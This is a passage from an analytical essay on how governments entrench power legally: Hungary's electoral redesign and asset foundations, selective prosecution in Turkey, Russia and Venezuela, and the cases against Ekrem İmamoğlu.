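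The constitution's rule on temporary absence covers any reason, so the judges did not need a new category to let Rodríguez take over, even if, as the tribunal's defenders could argue, the drafters never imagined a foreign army removing the president. The judges needed one only if she was to govern without a deadline. Under the ordinary rule, her 180 days would have run out in early July.

MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that in October Rodríguez was still acting president and was promising elections without giving a date. On 9 November, according to Prado's *Pérez Vivas y otros juristas exigen al TSJ pronunciarse sobre vacante presidencial* (2026), a group of jurists led by César Pérez Vivas, a former state governor, went to the tribunal to demand a ruling on the vacancy and a call for elections. The same court's January decision had made the delay possible. Several days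 later, the legal organisation Acceso a la Justicia pointed out in Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?* that the National Assembly had still not declared what kind of absence Maduro's was.

The tribunal's membership may soon change. In May 2026 the Assembly voted to raise the number of judges from 20 to 32. Chávez's supporters had made the same increase in 2004, but a later law reversed it. After the 2026 vote, the government and the opposition agreed, in talks that the United States promoted, to replace the entire bench. ABC Color's *Oposición venezolana ve reforma de ley como "un paso más"* (2026) reports that a committee of 11 Assembly members and 12 civil society representatives would select the candidates. Civil society's majority on the committee is an improvement for the opposition, which has long accused the government of appointing its allies.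 The government says its appointments followed the law.

The agreement leaves several decisions with officials. The committee expected to finish its shortlist around 17 December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Court Shortlist Due Near 17 Dec* (2026). The ombudsman, attorney general and comptroller general then make a second selection, and the Assembly, which has a pro-government majority, chooses the judges for single terms of 12 years. Sixteen of the 20 sitting judges have applied, according to Montero's *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan*.

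## Changing the election rules

A leader who has rewritten the constitution and filled the courts still needs to win elections, because his claim to act for the voters depends on it. He can improve his chances without falsifying votes. Every democracy needs rules on where district boundaries run, how votes turn into seats, who may vote, how parties may campaign and who settles disputes. The politicians who write these rules also compete under them, and a government with a large majority can choose rules that suit its own party.

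The result is electoral tilt, an advantage that one side gets from the rules themselves. It differs from fraud, which involves breaking the rules, for example by inventing ballots, buying votes or misreporting the count. An election can tilt heavily towards one party even if officials count every ballot honestly.

Election laws are useful for stealth authoritarianism because most have a respectable purpose. Varol gives the example of Zimbabwe, which required city residents to prove their address to register for the 2002 presidential election. Proof of address helps prevent fraud, but many city residents opposed President Robert Mugabe, and the rule shut out thousands who lived with relatives or had no utility bills. Other laws limit who can compete. Egypt opened its presidential election to several candidates in 2005, but in later elections a party could nominate a candidate only if it held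 at least 5 percent of the seats in each chamber of parliament, which only President Hosni Mubarak's party did.

### Fewer seats and a single round

Fidesz passed a new election law for Hungary in 2011. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, starting with the 2014 election. Voters now choose 106 members in single-member districts and 93 from national party lists. Those who live in Hungary have one vote for a district candidate and one for a party list.

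The law also abolished the second round of voting in the districts. A second round lets voters whose favourite has lost switch to another candidate. With one round, a government candidate with 40 percent of the vote beats two opponents with 30 percent each, even if the other 60 percent of voters would have preferred either opponent to the winner. Opposition parties therefore have to agree on a joint candidate before the election. If they also run a joint list, two parties need 10 percent of the list vote to win list seats and three or more need 15 percent, while a single party needs only 5 percent.

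The rules on who could run changed twice. Before the 2014 election, parliament made it easier to register candidates, as foreign observers had recommended. The Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, reported that 18 parties then ran, up from six in 2010, and that the authorities had encouraged small parties to take part. The extra parties gave voters more choice but could also split the vote against the government. In 2020 parliament made entry harder. A party now needs candidates in at least 71 of the 106 districts to run a national list, which is difficult for a small or new party.

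### The district map

With fewer seats, Hungary needed a new district map. A candidate who wins a district by one vote gets the same seat as one who wins by 10,000, so whoever draws the map can help a party by crowding its opponents' voters into a few districts. Drawing districts with fewer voters where a party is popular also helps it, because each seat there takes fewer votes to win.

In *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 6 April 2014* (2014), ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, welcomed the new election law's requirement for districts of more equal size. But many people told its observers that the government had drawn the boundaries to its own advantage, and critics said the process lacked independence and consultation. Parliament had also written the boundaries into a cardinal law, so only another two-thirds majority could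 change them.

As people moved, the districts became less equal in number of voters. The law allowed a district to deviate from the average by at most 20 percent. ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections and Referendum, 3 April 2022* (2022) found deviations of up to 33 percent, because parliament had broken its own election law by not correcting the map after the 2018 election.

In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the districts. Budapest, where the opposition had done best in 2022, lost two of its 18 seats, and the surrounding county gained two. Population changes were a good reason to revise the map, but no independent body drew it. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) still found 20 districts that deviated from the average by more than 10 percent, and by as much as 22 percent. Votes count for more in smaller districts, and Verfassungsblog's *Péter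 Magyar’s Cincinnatus Moment* (2026) points out that Fidesz was typically stronger in those districts. This is good evidence that votes were unequal, but it does not show how many seats Fidesz gained from the boundaries.

### Winner compensation

Countries that combine districts with party lists often use the lists to compensate parties that lose in the districts. Hungary's old law did this by adding the votes of losing candidates to their parties' totals. The 2011 law extended the compensation to the winning candidate's party, which now adds to its national list every vote the candidate did not need to win.

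Suppose three candidates in a district receive 25,000, 15,000 and 5,000 votes:

- The first candidate wins the seat.
- The losing candidates' parties add 15,000 and 5,000 votes to their national lists, provided they pass the threshold for list seats. Ordinary compensation would stop here, with 20,000 votes transferred.
- The winner needed only 15,001 votes to beat the runner-up. The other 9,999 go to the winning party's list.

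The winning party gets the seat and a third of the 29,999 transferred votes. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, calls this a double premium for winners.

The winner's surplus depends on the gap between first and second place, so it grows when the opposition is divided. If the two losing parties had backed one candidate, and that candidate had received all 20,000 of their votes, the surplus would have fallen to 4,999. In a single-round election, a divided opposition can therefore lose the district and also increase the votes that go to the winner's list.

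Transferred votes make up much of the total that decides the list seats. Political Capital's *Understanding the Hungarian electoral system* puts them at about 3.5 million in 2018, compared with 5.1 million list votes cast in Hungary and 223,000 cast by post from abroad. Most transferred votes usually come from losing candidates, so compensating winners has a smaller effect than these totals suggest. ODIHR calculated that compensating winners gave Fidesz six extra seats in 2014. Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats that year, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Without the six extra seats, it would still have had a comfortable governing majority but could not have amended the constitution alone.

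### Votes from abroad

In 2010 Hungary's parliament made citizenship available to many ethnic Hungarians living abroad. The new election law let citizens vote even if they had no home in Hungary. Citizens without a Hungarian address can vote by post, but only for a party list. Those who live abroad but keep an address in Hungary can vote for both a list and a district candidate, but they have to vote in person, usually at an embassy or consulate. Some people ODIHR interviewed in 2014 saw this as an attempt to give groups different voting rights on partisan grounds. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Hungary had objective reasons for the distinction.

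Governments have also made voting from abroad easier or harder depending on whom emigrants were likely to support. Varol's examples are Senegal, which set up polling stations in American and French cities where emigrants tended to favour the government, and Venezuela, where Chávez made it harder for opponents in Miami to vote.

By 2026, Hungary's postal register listed 496,286 people, more than 300,000 of them in Romania. Their direct influence is limited because their votes count only toward the 93 list seats. In 2018, postal votes made up about 2.5 percent of the total used to allocate those seats, worth roughly two seats even if every postal voter chose the same party. But Fidesz again won exactly 133 seats that year, the minimum needed to change the constitution, so two seats could decide whether it had that power.

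### Votes and seats from 2010 to 2026

The largest party won more than two-thirds of the seats in every Hungarian election from 2010 to 2026. The vote shares below are for the national lists.

| Election | Largest party | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 (old law) | Fidesz | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | just under 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
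| 2018 | Fidesz | under 50% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

The 2010 result came before any of Fidesz's changes. University of Navarra's *How to vote in Hungary’s 2026 elections?* describes the old system as an attempt to balance local representation with proportionality, but that system could also turn a modest majority of votes into two-thirds of the seats.

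The new law's effect is clearest in the 2014 election. The Orange Files' *2014 National Assembly Election* records that Fidesz won just under 45 percent of the list vote, about eight points less than in 2010, but its share of seats fell by only about one point. In 2018 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority, again with less than half the vote, according to Make Votes Matter, a British group that campaigns for proportional representation.

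A pro-government think tank, the Center for Fundamental Rights, defended the system after the 2014 election. XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014) reports its argument that the law "does not benefit a certain political group but the more popular force". The think tank attributed the larger gap between votes and seats to the higher proportion of district seats, not to winner compensation, and estimated that Fidesz would have won 61 percent of the seats under the old rules. That estimate weakens the defence, because it implies that the new law raised Fidesz from an ordinary governing majority to the two-thirds needed to rewrite the constitution. Both this estimate and ODIHR's assume people would have voted the same way under different rules, which is uncertain because parties adapt to the system they compete in.

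Healthy democracies can also produce large seat bonuses. In 1997 Tony Blair's Labour Party won 63 percent of the seats in Britain's House of Commons with 43 percent of the vote, a bonus almost as large as Fidesz's in 2014. But in Hungary a two-thirds majority in parliament could change the constitution, choose constitutional judges and lock ordinary policies into cardinal laws, so a few extra seats gave the winner much more power.

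### Campaign rules and the election commission

Besides the seat formulas, the government changed the rules for campaigning. No party could buy political advertising on radio or television, but the ban restrained the opposition more because the government could still advertise in its own name. In 2014 its advertisements were almost identical to those of Fidesz. Amendments in 2018 exempted state communications from the campaign rules (Hispán 2026, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly). In 2025 parliament abolished limits on campaign spending.

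The news on public television reinforced this advantage. ODIHR monitored the main state channel in 2026 and found that the government received about 43 percent of airtime and Fidesz another 22 percent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza received about 29 percent, mostly in a negative tone.

Complaints about such practices went to the National Election Commission. Parliament elects seven of the commission's members by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms, and parties with a group in parliament send one member each. Until 2022, other parties running national lists could also send a voting member during the election period. An amendment that year took away these members' votes, so in 2026 the representative of Tisza, the government's main challenger, could speak but not vote.

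ODIHR found that the members of Hungary's election commission chosen by parliament regularly voted together with those sent by Fidesz and its ally. The commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the pre-election complaints, often with questionable reasoning, and its decisions on the rest mostly favoured the ruling party. Higher bodies overturned many decisions, sometimes so close to election day that it was too late to do much for a party that had already lost weeks of fair coverage. Yet the same election administration organised the vote efficiently and published its decisions on time, which made the government's advantages harder to dismiss as ordinary fraud.

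### When another party comes first

In April 2026 the election rules Fidesz had written helped its opponent, Tisza. According to the *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), by Political Capital and other civil society groups, Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 seats, on a record turnout of almost 80 percent. Fidesz won 38.6 percent of the vote and 52 seats, or 26 percent of parliament, and the far-right Our Homeland party took the other six seats. Sadurski's *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (2026) points out that this was almost the 2022 result with the parties' names swapped.

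Winner compensation and single-round voting help whichever party comes first. These rules suited Fidesz while it faced several smaller opponents and could expect to win most districts with less than half the vote. Verfassungsblog attributes the design to the party's belief that it would always be the largest. When most of the opposition's voters moved to Tisza, Fidesz lost districts and received a smaller share of seats than of votes.

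Political Capital concluded that Tisza would have comfortably reached its two-thirds majority without winner compensation, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). More than half of Hungary's seats are in single-member districts, and a party that wins 53 percent of the vote against one strong rival will usually win most of them.

Other advantages are harder for a challenger to use. It gains control of public advertising and state media only after it wins. The elected members of the election commission keep their seats until September 2031 unless parliament changes the law or they leave early. A party that wants to protect itself against defeat would therefore do better to rely on long appointments than on a seat bonus. Fidesz used both, and the bonus gave Tisza enough seats to amend the constitution, which Magyar's government has already begun to do.

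### Turkey and Venezuela

Turkey's seat bonus in 2002 was larger than any in Hungary, but Erdoğan's party did not create the rule behind it. Since the early 1980s a party had needed 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. The rule was meant to produce stable governments after two decades of weak coalitions. In November 2002 some 15 million of about 32 million votes went to parties below the threshold. Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, which had never governed, received about 11 million votes, or 34 percent, and won 64 percent of the seats.

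Erdoğan later defended the threshold, saying it had given the country a decade of stability without coalitions. The threshold was especially hard on parties representing the Kurdish minority. They often ran their candidates as independents to get around it, which cost them public funding. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the threshold in 2008, finding that preventing a fragmented parliament was a legitimate aim.

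In Venezuela, by contrast, Chávez designed the rules for electing the 1999 constituent assembly himself. His side's share of seats exceeded its share of votes by about 35 points, only slightly more than the 30-point gap that benefited Erdoğan's party under an inherited rule. A gap between votes and seats shows how strongly a system favours the winner, but proving that someone intended it requires other evidence, such as who wrote the rules and when.

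### What observers could call fraud

Election observers found little ballot stuffing or false counting in Hungary. In 2026 international observers rated voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited, along with virtually all the counts they watched. ODIHR concluded that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field", much the same conclusion it had reached in 2022. That description of the unfairness is accurate, but an opposition party cannot use it as grounds for asking a court to annul a result.

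Some of what observers reported would be illegal if proved. In 2022 they found numerous cases of fraudulent signatures in candidates' registration papers, and in 2026 they received credible reports of vote buying and of pressure on Roma voters who depended on public work schemes. Hispán was particularly concerned by reports that people, mostly Roma, had discovered at the polling station that someone had registered them as minority voters without their consent. They could still vote for a district candidate, but they could cast their list vote only for a minority list, not a party list.

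The postal vote was harder to judge because Hungarian officials had little ability to supervise what took place abroad. Anyone may collect and hand in another person's postal ballot without written authorisation, and organisations linked to Fidesz did so in neighbouring countries. Entries on the postal register stay valid for ten years, and civil society groups said the authorities did not reliably remove people who had died. Observers could describe how someone might abuse these rules, but they could not establish how often it happened. In Venezuela in 2024, by comparison, the dispute was about the count itself, because the authorities announced a winner and withheld the voting records.

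Courts have occasionally found a Hungarian election rule unlawful. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights held that the system for minority voters was discriminatory and violated the right to free elections. Parliament had not changed the system by the April 2026 election, when about 74,000 people were registered as minority voters and none of the minority lists won a seat.

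## Using ordinary law against opponents

Changes to election rules are public and affect every party. A government can also weaken particular opponents without changing any law, through selective enforcement, which means enforcing existing laws strictly against them and loosely against its allies.

Suppose a country has 100 mayors from the governing party and 100 from the opposition, and 20 in each group have broken the rules on public contracts. Prosecutors charge 18 of the opposition mayors and one from the governing party. All 19 are guilty, and an honest judge could convict each of them. The bias appears only when someone compares the mayors who were charged with those who were not, and most of the evidence about the second group is in the prosecutors' files.

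Broad laws make it easier to punish opponents because more people break them. Corrales cites Venezuela's 2014 law on prices, which banned profits above 30 percent and made "economic destabilization" an offence. Officials could interpret that phrase to include even spreading a rumour, so they had many businesses they could choose to punish.

A government also needs to know who has broken which law. After the attacks of September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, urged its members to set up financial intelligence units. Russia staffed its unit with KGB veterans and put it under Vladimir Putin's formal control, and the Task Force praised it as exemplary. According to Varol, Putin used it to gather material for blackmailing, discrediting or prosecuting his opponents. Holding such material can deter people even without a prosecution.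 The unit's head described its job as knowing "everything about everybody" and said that people held back because they knew what it could do to them.

### Libel, tax and corruption cases

Every democracy has some form of libel law so that people can defend their reputations. A politician who sues a critic can benefit even if he loses, because the critic has to pay for a defence. As Turkey's prime minister, Erdoğan sued perhaps hundreds of private individuals for insulting him, including a student theatre group.

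A lawsuit also attracts less attention than censorship. When Turkish authorities seized an unpublished book about Islamist influence in the police, someone posted the text online and more than 100,000 readers downloaded it in one day.

A government defending a strict libel law can also cite Australia, whose High Court requires speakers to justify damaging statements about public officials. In the United States, the official must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Supreme Court set that standard in 1964, when Southern officials had filed libel claims totalling $388 million against news organisations and civil rights leaders. The standard made every libel suit by a public official harder to win, so critics did not have to prove that an official had sued for political reasons.

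Tax and corruption cases are harder to challenge as political because prosecutors often have good evidence. The oil executive Mikhail Khodorkovsky funded Russian opposition parties and confirmed in April 2003 that he would enter politics. Prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and fraud a few months later, and a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights found violations in how Russia had detained him, but not enough evidence that the prosecution was political.

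In Turkey, tax inspectors could pressure newspapers through the large corporations that owned them. In 2009 the authorities fined Doğan, the country's largest media group, $2.5 billion, a few months after Erdoğan had urged the public to boycott its newspapers. They later reduced the fine to about $600 million, but Doğan still had to sell two of the country's largest newspapers and its main television station.

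An investigation can cost its target money before it reaches any conclusion. During Turkey's 2013 protests, a hotel owned by the Koç Group, the country's largest company, sheltered people from tear gas. Erdoğan accused the group of aiding unlawful activities, and a few weeks later the finance ministry raided its three main energy companies to audit their accounts. The ministry called the audits routine, but the group lost an estimated $930 million in market value the next day.

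### Foreign funding and the right to stand

Many countries restrict foreign money in politics, and voters have good reason to want such rules. The United States has banned political contributions by foreign nationals since 1966. Russia's 2012 law went further and required non-governmental groups that received foreign funding and engaged in political activities to register as "foreign agents". Officials then audited organisations such as Memorial and Transparency International. Putin said the audits only checked whether the groups were obeying the law and pursuing their declared goals.

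Other governments have made foreign grants difficult to use without banning them. Belarus taxed them heavily, and Uzbekistan required groups to receive them through designated banks, which could refuse to release the money. Venezuela's 2010 law instead barred groups that defended political rights or monitored public bodies from taking any foreign funds, and their directors could lose the right to run for office for up to eight years.

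Hungary's parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office in December 2023 to investigate foreign influence on public life. The office could request information and publish its conclusions, but it could not fine or prosecute anyone. The organisations it investigated therefore had no penalty to appeal, but a report accusing them of serving foreign interests could scare away donors. In 2024 the office opened inquiries into Transparency International's Hungarian branch and Átlátszó, an investigative news site.

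Under some rules on who may stand for election, a minor legal defeat can end a political career. Singapore, like a number of other countries, bars people with undischarged bankruptcies from public office. Between 1971 and 1993, 11 opposition leaders there became ineligible by declaring bankruptcy after being sued. Neither the libel law nor the bankruptcy rule is unusual, but together they let a politician remove a rival by winning damages the rival cannot pay.

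### Licences, fines and newsprint in Venezuela

Chávez's government made Venezuela's media less independent mainly through regulation. A 2000 law allowed it to suspend or revoke a broadcaster's licence when this was "convenient for the interests of the nation". In 2007 the regulator refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a private television channel. A refusal to renew is easier to defend than a closure, because broadcasters seldom have a right to another term. The regulator also imposed heavy charges on another private channel, Globovisión, for supposed violations of the media law. The charges continued until 2013, when new owners bought the channel and it began censoring itself.

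A 2010 law gave the Venezuelan state a monopoly on currency trading, so when officials denied newspapers the foreign currency they needed to buy paper, the newspapers had no other legal source. Corrales cites Reporters Without Borders, which counted at least 37 newspapers that by 2014 had reduced their circulation because they lacked paper. *Tal Cual*, a daily critical of the government, became a weekly in early 2015.

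Corrales found that the share of newspapers that were independent fell from 100 percent in 1998, the year before Chávez took office, to 56 percent in 2014. The share of television channels that were independent fell from 88 percent to 46 percent over the same period. He could not determine the position of another 22 percent of newspapers in 2014, so the true share of independent newspapers may have been higher.

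The number of independent television channels rose from 21 to about 48 as the total grew from 24 to 105. Their share fell because the number of state channels and local "communitarian" channels grew faster. The communitarian channels were supposed to be independent, but only those that supported the government received state funding, and they had few other sources of money.

Counting channels also gives a small local station the same weight as a national one, so their coverage is better evidence. No television channel broadcast a major opposition march in Caracas in January 2015. Globovisión later spent at most five minutes on the opposition leaders' statements. On the day of the march, most public channels carried a speech by Maduro that lasted over an hour.

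### Leaving the law unused

Non-use of the law was especially important in Venezuela's elections. Corrales counted more than 45 types of irregularity in the 16 elections held under Chávez and Maduro. For example, the authorities let polling stations stay open past their scheduled hours and made only cursory checks of the results. When Venezuela held local elections in December 2013, three of the electoral council's five members had terms that had expired.

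The figure of 45 counts types of irregularity, not incidents, and does not measure how many votes they changed. Corrales also includes outright violations of the law, such as the illegal use of public funds in campaigns. Pressure from the opposition ended some of these practices, but new ones tended to appear at each election. An opponent who complains that a law is not being enforced usually has to ask the authorities to act against people those same authorities are protecting. Going to court can get around this, but only if the judges are independent of the government.

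### The cases against Ekrem İmamoğlu

Ekrem İmamoğlu was elected mayor of Istanbul in 2019 for the Republican People's Party (CHP), then Turkey's main opposition party, and became Erdoğan's strongest rival. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University annulled his degree. Police detained him the next day in a corruption investigation, shortly before he was due to announce his candidacy for president. He has been in custody since.

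The annulment matters because Turkey's constitution requires presidential candidates to have completed higher education, according to Bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention* (2026). İmamoğlu began his studies at a university in northern Cyprus and transferred to Istanbul in 1990. According to the pro-government Daily Sabah's *Jailed Istanbul mayor loses diploma as top court cites irregularities*, the courts found that Turkey did not recognise the Cypriot university at the time. They also found that Istanbul University had closed applications early and not ranked applicants by grades.

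Sputnik Türkiye's *Danıştay temyiz itirazını reddetti* (2026) reports that the lower court also found that İmamoğlu's average grade was lower than the other applicants' and that the student register falsely listed him and eight others as coming from a different university. The court called the entry deliberate and rejected his claim to have acted in good faith.

These findings are specific, and anyone who considers the annulment political has to answer them. But most of them concern how university officials ran admissions in 1990, and the university annulled the degree 35 years later, the day before the arrest. The Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, held that the delay didn't matter because the errors were so plain. It rejected İmamoğlu's final appeal in November 2026. Most reports date the ruling to 25 November, but Sputnik Türkiye had reported it on the 19th.

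By then İmamoğlu had obtained another degree, a business economics diploma from Vrije Universiteit Brussel dated July 2026, when he was in prison. Ankara prosecutors are investigating a possible forgery involving the diploma. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that the university confirmed it had enrolled him in 2025 and said it had replaced exams he could not sit in detention with written assignments. Even if the diploma is genuine, it needs recognition from Turkey's higher education council, whose report Istanbul University used as the basis for annulling his first degree.

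The corruption trial has 436 defendants. Prosecutors accuse İmamoğlu of leading a criminal organisation and of 142 acts, including bribery, bid-rigging and violations of forestry and mining laws. They are seeking up to 2,352 years in prison. He denies the charges. On 26 November 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled by 14 votes to 1 that his detention had not violated his rights. The trial will resume on 4 January 2027, according to Yeni Akit's *‘İmamoğlu suç örgütü’ davası 4 Ocak’a ertelendi* (2026).

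İmamoğlu has also faced several smaller cases. Cyprus Mail's *Jailed Istanbul mayor’s degree permanently annulled after final appeal rejected* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a court sentenced him to 20 months for insulting and threatening Istanbul's chief prosecutor, Akın Gürlek, who has since become justice minister. Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu faces 3 hearings on same day* (2026) describes a day in July 2026 when he stood trial for corruption, espionage and forging his Istanbul degree. He has to defend himself in each case separately, even if he thinks they all have the same purpose.

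### The court cases over the CHP's leadership

The courts also intervened in the leadership of İmamoğlu's party, the CHP. In November 2023 a party congress elected Özgür Özel leader in place of Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, and in 2024 the party won decisive victories in local elections. In May 2026 an appeal court in Ankara annulled the congress over allegations that Özel's supporters had bribed delegates, and reinstated Kılıçdaroğlu. Özel left to found the New Party and took 90 members of parliament with him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress*. The New Party became the largest opposition party in parliament.

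On 18 November 2026 a criminal court convicted İmamoğlu and eight others of rigging the congress vote. It sentenced each to two years and one month in prison and banned them from politics. They denied the allegations and had two weeks to appeal. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the sentences would not take effect until higher courts approved them. If the courts do, Istanbul's city council may have to elect a new mayor, and the split in the opposition could allow Erdoğan's coalition to win the post.

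The criminal court published its reasons on 30 November in a 114-page judgment. NTV's *CHP kurultay davasında gerekçeli karar açıklandı* (2026) reports that the court found five municipalities had hired 24 delegates or their relatives. One witness said he had received 100,000 lira in cash and supermarket cards worth about 1.5 million lira to hand out to delegates, and police found photographs of boxes of the cards on his phone. If this evidence is sound, delegates sold their votes, and a court in any democracy might have to consider whether the result could stand.

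The judges also relied on indictments from unfinished trials in Istanbul and on the appeal court's decision to annul the congress. The indictments contain accusations that no court has yet tested. The appeal court's decision concerned the same bribery allegations, so it added little independent support.

### Whether the Turkish courts acted independently

Turkey's government says that the courts are independent and that politicians have no part in these cases. Some of the record fits this. The criminal court acquitted three defendants in the congress case, including the mayor of İzmir, and the Council of State ruled unanimously on the degree. The courts have also given detailed reasons, which critics can check against the evidence.

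Unanimity is weaker evidence where the government has strongly influenced the choice of judges, as it has in Turkey since the constitutional amendments of 2010 and 2017. The timing also supports the critics' view, because the degree and corruption cases both reached a critical point just before İmamoğlu was due to announce his candidacy. İlter Turan, an emeritus professor in Istanbul, told Rzeczpospolita's *Główny rywal Erdogana wyeliminowany* that the transfer between universities involved nothing illegal, and that the aim of pursuing İmamoğlu was to eliminate Erdoğan's most dangerous competitor.

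The same Polish newspaper reports that the authorities have arrested 36 CHP mayors and that 63 New Party members of parliament could lose their immunity. These numbers are consistent with selective enforcement but do not prove it, because opposition mayors may have broken the law too. Proof would require knowing how prosecutors treated governing-party mayors when they had similar evidence against them.

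## Moving power into foundations, companies and contracts

Prosecutors and tax inspectors answer to whoever governs, so a party that loses an election can no longer use them, but its allies can keep property and long-term contracts. A government can therefore prepare for defeat by placing public assets under private law, the rules for owners, companies and contracts. This also weakens oversight, because constitutional limits and freedom-of-information duties mainly bind the state, and voters cannot dismiss a private foundation's trustees. Orbán's government moved universities, land and shares in large companies out of the state in this way.

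### How a Hungarian asset foundation worked

Hungarians call these bodies *kekva*, an abbreviation for a public-interest asset management foundation with a public task, such as running a university. The National Assembly's *Act IX of 2021 on public interest asset management foundations* (2021) set common rules for them. As the rules stood in 2023, the government could set up a foundation in four steps:

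1. Parliament listed the foundation and its public task in an annex to the act, and the state gave it assets worth at least 600 million forints (about €1.7 million). The gift could include buildings and company shares.
2. A minister named the first board, which had at most five trustees.
3. The minister handed the board the "founder's rights", which include choosing trustees. The state could not take these rights back, and the board could not pass them to anyone else.
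4. When a seat fell vacant, the board and the foundation's supervisory board filled it together. They also decided on dismissals.

After the fourth step, elected officials had no say in who ran the foundation unless its founding deed gave them one. Ministers kept the right to appoint trustees at a few foundations.

The act let trustees hold any other office, so serving ministers could join the boards. The unsigned *List of Public Trust Funds Performing a Public Function* (2021) shows that the finance minister chaired a cultural foundation, the justice minister chaired the foundation that ran the University of Miskolc, and the foreign minister sat on the board of a third. All three could keep their seats indefinitely. The boards also included academics, bankers and company directors, some with no obvious tie to Fidesz.

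Hungarian law also lets private founders, such as wealthy families, transfer the founder's rights to the foundation or its board, as Mondaq's *Foundation trusts set for introduction in Hungary* explains. But a family that does this gives up control of its own money, whereas Orbán's government gave up every later government's control of public property.

By June 2026 there were 34 such foundations, which controlled 21 universities, according to the Macedonian news site Republika. Tüske (2026), in *Hivatalos*, counts 37. A news report reproduced by CIMPLE (2021) estimated that foundation institutions would have about 70 percent of university enrolment from autumn 2021. According to Infostart's *Kijelölték a kekvák élére az elszámolási biztosokat, megjelent a rendelet a megszűnésükről* (2026), the new government, citing the State Audit Office, put the property involved at more than 3,000 billion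 forints (over €8 billion) by 2024. This included stakes in the oil company MOL and the drugmaker Richter, whose dividends had previously gone to the state.

The 2021 act justified the model as a way to give the foundations long-term stability and independence from the government. Foundations run respected universities in other countries, and a university may well want protection from ministers, but that argument is hard to accept when ministers sit on the board. In 2020, students at SZFE, Budapest's university of theatre and film, blockaded their campus for more than two months over the sudden arrival of a new board chaired by an ally of Orbán.

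Public oversight was also weaker. The foundations could freely manage and sell what the state had given them, and public-finance rules did not apply to the gifts. Each foundation had an outside auditor who could take unlawful conduct to court, but the founder chose the auditor or let the foundation choose one with a court's approval. When Magyar's government took over, it ordered the non-university foundations to report on their assets by 15 July 2026. F. Szabó wrote the next day, in *Itt a vége, az MCC mellett két hét múlva felszámolják* (2026), that it was still unclear how much of the property remained.

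### What made the foundations hard to undo

The 2021 act combined four kinds of protection, each with a plausible purpose.

| Protection | What the act provided |
| --- | --- |
| Property rights | The foundation owned the state's gifts. If parliament changed its public task, the assets for that task could return to the donor only for payment. |
| Trustees' tenure | The boards controlled appointments and dismissals, and many trustees had no fixed term. |
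| Contracts | Where the state paid for a public task by contract, a framework agreement had to run for 15 to 25 years. |
| Supermajority rules | Later laws on the foundations' core affairs bound them only if parliament passed these as cardinal provisions, which need a two-thirds vote. |

The act also barred the state from taking a public task away from a foundation. Where a foundation managed property that stayed in the state's name, the state needed the foundation's consent to sell or mortgage it. In 2024 parliament added that trustees were subordinate only to the law and the founding deed, which is similar to the wording constitutions often use to protect judges (Magyar Közlöny, *Act LIII of 2024 amending Act IX of 2021*, 2024).

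A new government with a simple majority would still have had some influence over the universities because, although the framework agreements were long, ministers could commit money under the detailed funding agreements for at most a year ahead. Control over yearly funding would have given it less influence over a foundation with a large endowment, such as the one behind Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college for talented students. That foundation had assets of nearly 575 billion forints, according to 444's *Műemlék szállodák és félkész gigaberuházások* (2026). Its chairman was Balázs Orbán, who had been the prime minister's political director.

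### The Sixteenth Amendment

Magyar's party, Tisza, had the two-thirds majority it needed to remove these protections. On 15 June 2026 parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which also limited prime ministers to eight years in office. Debrecen Sun's *Parliament votes* (2026) reports a vote of 135 to 50, with six abstentions. The amendment gave the state the founder's rights over the existing foundations and the power to dissolve them. When a foundation closes, everything the state gave it returns to the state free of charge, along with the income from those assets and any assets that replaced them.

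The first draft covered more than assets that had come from the state, but Tisza later narrowed it to those, according to Bódog (2026) in *Az állam visszakéri a pénzt a kekváktól*. The change mattered for foundations with private contributors, such as MOL – New Europe, which got part of its starting capital from the oil company MOL.

Under the 2021 act, if a foundation closed without a successor, the founder already received whatever property was left after creditors were paid. But a new government had no power to close a foundation. Tisza could also have changed the act by a two-thirds vote, but putting the recovery in the constitution made it much harder to challenge in court.

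Fidesz challenged the clause anyway. It accepted that parliament had followed the correct procedure but argued that the clause was not a genuine constitutional rule, because it dealt with a closed group of existing foundations. ma.hu's *Visszautasította az Alkotmánybíróság a Fidesz egyik alaptörvény-módosítás elleni beadványát* (2026) also reports a complaint that the clause retroactively attached a legal disadvantage to past events, with no transitional safeguards.

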